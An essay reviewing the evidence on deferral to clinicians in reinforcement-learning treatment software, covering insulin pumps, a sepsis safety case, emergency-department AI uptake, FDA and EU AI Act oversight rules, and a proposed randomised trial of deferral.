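Only a trial on a working ward can measure how a handover affects patients, and few treatment policies learned from records have been tested in one. For *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues searched the intensive care literature up to March 2022. They screened 1,033 articles and included 36, of which 30 described prototypes or models and six were validation studies. The software appeared to outperform clinicians in all of them, but only in records of past patients, and no study had shown better patient outcomes. The reviewers judged every article to have a high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers had evaluated their policies.

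Later reviews cover more specialties. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found 46 studies of personalised treatment from 2014 to 2024, concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 173 studies on the timing of drug doses and concluded that many of the methods still need rigorous clinical validation.

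Prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, are also a minority across medical AI. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* cites a 2021 review in which 18 of 494 intensive-care studies were prospective. So were 12 of 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* and 8 of 20 in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*. Much of this software predicts or detects illness rather than choosing a treatment.

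The review of predictive systems also shows that real use can fall well short of what estimates from records assume. In the six studies that reported usage, clinicians used the software in 45% to 89% of eligible cases. In four other studies, they overrode 12% to 38% of alerts. If doctors consulted treatment software for 60% of decisions and overrode a quarter of its recommendations, it would determine only 45% of treatments.

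### Software that has dosed patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested RL-DITR, software that learns a model of how patients' blood glucose responds to insulin and uses it to train a dosing policy. In a trial with 16 hospital patients, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. But the trial had no control group, and glucose often falls anyway when hospital staff adjust insulin every day.

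Zhao cites a study in which reinforcement learning controlled sedation with the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers. Poller, Keown and colleagues (2008) tested simpler software in a much larger trial, *An international multicenter randomized study of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage vs. medical staff dosage*. They randomly assigned 13,219 patients at 32 centres to have their anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, dosed with a computer program or by medical staff alone. Overall, bleeding and clotting events did not differ significantly between the groups.

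*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a US study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia, in which the adjusted odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support software. If 10% of patients would have died without the software, about 6.4% would die with it. The review found mixed results for decision support in general, and it distinguishes tools built into clinicians' work from those that only send alerts.

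None of these trials compared the same software with and without deferral. The favourable sepsis results for the AI Clinician and OVISS are estimates from patient records.

### Insulin pumps that hand dosing back

Of the systems in everyday use, automated insulin delivery is the closest to treatment deferral. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. The person wearing the pump still enters meals and takes over the rest of the dosing when the system leaves automatic mode.

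Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, left automatic mode for fairly simple reasons, such as missing or doubtful sensor readings, or the pump having run at its maximum rate for four hours or its minimum rate for two and a half. The pump first switched to a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes. If the problem persisted, it went back to the rates the user had programmed.

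These triggers depend on the sensor and the pump's recent output, not on a posterior over patient models or an estimate of whether the user would dose better. Four hours at the maximum rate suggests something is wrong, such as a blocked tube or an infection, but by then the user's glucose has probably been high for some time. SLTD is meant to hand over before such harm occurs.

If the pump's user is asleep and doesn't respond, though, she still gets insulin at the programmed rates. SLTD has no such fallback, because its calculation assumes that the clinician always makes the deferred decision.

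*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested a different system with 168 people. Those with automated delivery had glucose in the target range 71% of the time, compared with 59% for those with a sensor and an ordinary pump. The median user spent 90% of the time in automatic mode. The other 10%, about 2.4 hours a day, can include sensor gaps and periods when the user switched automation off, so it is not a deferral rate.

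The trial also can't show whether handing control back to users helped, because it did not vary when the system did this. A trial could test this by randomly assigning users longer or shorter time limits before the pump leaves automatic mode.

### Doctors who stopped opening the software

Hospital software is useful only if busy staff choose to use it. A 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine* tested SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department for four weeks. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the software. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

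Doctors' use of the software fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. The hourly figure fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the department got busier later in the shift. Neither fatigue nor a busier department explains the fall over four weeks, because doctors worked early and late hours in every week. They may have decided that the software was seldom worth opening. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they evidently still found it useful for some tasks.

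Doctors could choose whether to open SHAKED, but a deferral requires a response. If a doctor had to open the software to see a deferral, she would miss many of them late in her shift. An alert would reach her, but it would interrupt her when she was least willing to use the software.

The absence of adverse events is also only limited evidence of safety. If half of the patients were in the unit with SHAKED, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 190.

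### A safety case for the AI Clinician

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries write a *safety case* before a system goes into use. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose and setting. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) produced part of the evidence that a safety case for the AI Clinician would need in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They started with four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment, and counted how often clinicians had created each one in 984,269 recorded time steps.

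| Hazardous treatment | Steps at which it could occur | Clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, with arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low arterial pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, with normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 37.4% |

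They then checked what the AI Clinician would have recommended at the same steps. It chose the hazardous treatment less often than clinicians did for three of the hazards. For the hazard listed third in the table, which was very rare, the difference was not statistically significant.

They then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which they chose by trial and error. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original policy would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because this avoided leaving low blood pressure untreated.

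The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. Festor and colleagues point out that some drop was inevitable because the new score subtracts the penalties. The estimates are hard to believe. The AI Clinician's reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, so a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died. The hazard counts are better evidence because they don't require predicting how patients would have fared. However, they cover the software's behavior only in states that patients reached under clinicians' care, and its doses could lead patients into other states.

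Even after retraining, the policy would have made nearly 19,000 hazardous recommendations. Zhao warns against using penalties alone to enforce strict clinical limits, because a policy can offset the penalty with reward elsewhere. Developers could instead block the four treatments or defer whenever the policy proposes one.

Deferral is a doubtful remedy for untreated low blood pressure, because clinicians left it untreated in more than half of the recorded cases. Some probably had good reason, since the untreated patients tended to be less ill in other respects, and some may have been receiving end-of-life care that the researchers' exclusions missed. Deferring to the doctor would help if she knows why this patient can tolerate low pressure, but not if she was too busy to notice it. In the second case, an alert that names the hazard would probably help more than a message that the software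 has deferred.

Festor and colleagues suggest combining these safety limits with estimates of the software's uncertainty. A safety case for deferral would also have to cover hazards that the four scenarios leave out. The software might keep a decision that it should have handed over, nobody might answer a handover in time, or the doctor might take over without knowing which doses the patient has already had. Hospital records contain evidence only on the first of these hazards.

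### Stages of evidence and levels of autonomy

Zhao arranges the evidence for a treatment policy in six stages, the "evidence ladder". Later stages depend on earlier ones and cannot replace them. For deferral, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What developers need to show | Evidence on deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The states, rewards and handovers make clinical sense | SLTD defines them but assumes that a clinician is always free |
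| Identification | The records allow a fair comparison of software and clinicians | Weak for treatments that clinicians seldom chose, and open to hidden confounding |
| Estimation | Deferral improves expected outcomes | Boominathan and colleagues' antibiotic study, for single decisions |
| Stress testing | The benefit survives changes in patients and practice | Goel and colleagues' games and robots |
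| Prospective study | Deferral helps on a real ward | None in the trials described above |
| Monitoring after launch | The benefit lasts | None in the trials described above |

Zhao recommends a silent deployment after stress testing and before a controlled trial, in which the software runs on current patients but nobody sees its output. This would show, at no risk to patients, how many handovers a ward could expect on each shift and whether handovers tend to arrive together. It would not show how doctors respond to a handover, because they would receive none.

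Deferral makes monitoring harder. Once the software makes most routine decisions, new records no longer contain clinicians' choices in those cases, so SLTD's estimate of the clinician policy could go out of date.

The evidence a system needs also depends on how much it does without a person's approval. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in November, propose five levels:

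- **A0:** the software provides information.
- **A1:** it gives advice.
- **A2:** it prepares an order, and a person approves that order before it takes effect.
- **A3:** it acts within set limits without approval for each case.
- **A4:** it manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes.

Deferral has different consequences at each level. The AI Clinician is at A1, where deferral would mean that the doctor sees no suggested dose. At A2, the doctor would have to write the order herself. SLTD's calculation fits A3 best, because it assumes that patients receive the software's treatment unless the system defers. A handover then moves one decision from A3 to a lower level. An unanswered handover is most dangerous at A3, because staff there have come to expect treatment to continue without them.

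The scale applies to each task and action, so one system can be at several levels. An insulin pump's background flow would be at A3, while a meal dose that the user must confirm would be at A2. Liu and Liu want each grant of authority to be justified by a safety case specific to where the software is used. They also want controls that withhold or downgrade an action when its supporting conditions fail, and deferral could be one such control. They consider greater autonomy optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

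### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much treatment software as a medical device, but the law exempts some decision support. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance is not binding. It dates from 29 January 2026, when it replaced a version issued on 6 January. To be exempt, software has to meet four criteria:

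1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

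Insulin software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor fails the first criterion, because the FDA counts these repeated readings as a pattern. A sepsis system that analyses continuous blood pressure would probably fail it too. Routine vital signs from separate examinations generally do not count as a pattern.

Urgency is another obstacle. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the 6 January version, the FDA doubts whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently when a decision is time-critical. The agency has not defined "time-critical", but septic shock would be hard to exclude. The same version relaxed the rules for software that gives a single recommendation, such as one dose. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*,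 the FDA will not enforce device requirements on such software if the recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets all the other criteria.

The fourth criterion conflicts with the main practical reason for deferral, which is to let doctors rely on the recommendations that remain. A company that sold its software on that promise would be inviting doctors to rely primarily on it, so the software would be a device. The FDA could still allow it onto the market, but it would have to meet the requirements for devices.

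The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 will require hospitals that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

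The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Treatment software that needs an independent assessment under medical-device law would fall under the later date. The Commission can also limit duties that duplicate equally protective product law, so the details for medical devices could still change.

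Deferral alone would not satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It involves a doctor only in the cases the software defers, but the duty of human oversight also covers the decisions the software makes itself. The hospital would need someone able to monitor those decisions and stop the software, even when its uncertainty is low.

### A trial that would test deferral

Hospital insulin dosing would be a good place to start. Doctors adjust doses repeatedly, and a sensor shows the result within hours. The software would work at level A2, so that a doctor approves every dose. Researchers would compare four groups:

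- **Usual care:** doctors choose every dose without the software.
- **Software without deferral:** the software prepares every dose, and a doctor approves or changes it.
- **Uncertainty-based deferral:** the software prepares no dose when its deferral rule applies, and a doctor chooses.
- **Random deferral:** the software hands over the same share of decisions, chosen by chance.

Comparing uncertainty-based deferral with random deferral would show whether the system defers the right cases. Comparing it with software that never defers would show whether deferral helps at all, and comparing it with usual care would show whether the software is worth using.

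The main outcome would be the share of time that glucose stays in the target range. If this varies between patients with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, about 180 patients per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Assigning whole wards to a group would prevent doctors from applying what they learn from the software to patients who are meant to be treated without it. But patients on the same ward tend to have similar results, so with 20 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the trial would need about 350 patients per group.

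A sepsis trial would have to be much larger than an insulin trial. If 40% of patients die under one approach, detecting a fall to 35% takes about 1,500 patients per group, and detecting a fall to 39% takes about 37,500. The smaller fall is more likely, because deferral changes only some decisions. However, we could learn little about early deferral from an insulin trial, because insulin acts within hours. A later trial would have to study an illness in which harm takes longer to appear.

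Researchers would measure response time from when the system defers to when a doctor enters a dose. An average could hide a few dangerous delays, so they should also report how many handovers take longer than, say, 30 minutes, and at which hour of the shift these occur. If no one responds within 15 minutes, the system would alert a second clinician, and a fallback agreed in advance for each patient would apply until someone does. The analysis would include patients whose handovers went unanswered, because unanswered handovers are part of the effect of deferral on a real ward.

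A missed deferral is a harmful plan that the software keeps. Some would be found when a doctor changes the prepared dose, or when the patient's glucose falls too low within a few hours of it. To find others, specialists would review a random sample of decisions without knowing which ones the software had deferred. If 2% of kept plans are harmful, a sample with 500 kept plans would include about ten harmful ones, giving an estimated range of roughly 1% to 4% for the true rate. The random-deferral group would provide a second check, because doctors would receive some decisions that the uncertainty rule would have kept. If patients do better after those handovers than after similar decisions that the software keeps, the rule is missing cases it should defer.

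An independent board would apply stopping rules fixed before the trial. Suppose 2% of patients normally have a severe episode of low glucose. A rule that stops a group if six of its first 90 patients have one would trigger by chance about 1% of the time. If the true rate were 8%, the rule would trigger only about 73% of the time, so the board would need to check again as more patients join. It should require much stronger evidence to stop early for benefit, because early results often exaggerate benefit. The board should also pause the trial after any software update. It should do the same if more than one handover in 20 goes unanswered past the time limit, because the ward then has too few staff for deferral to be safe.
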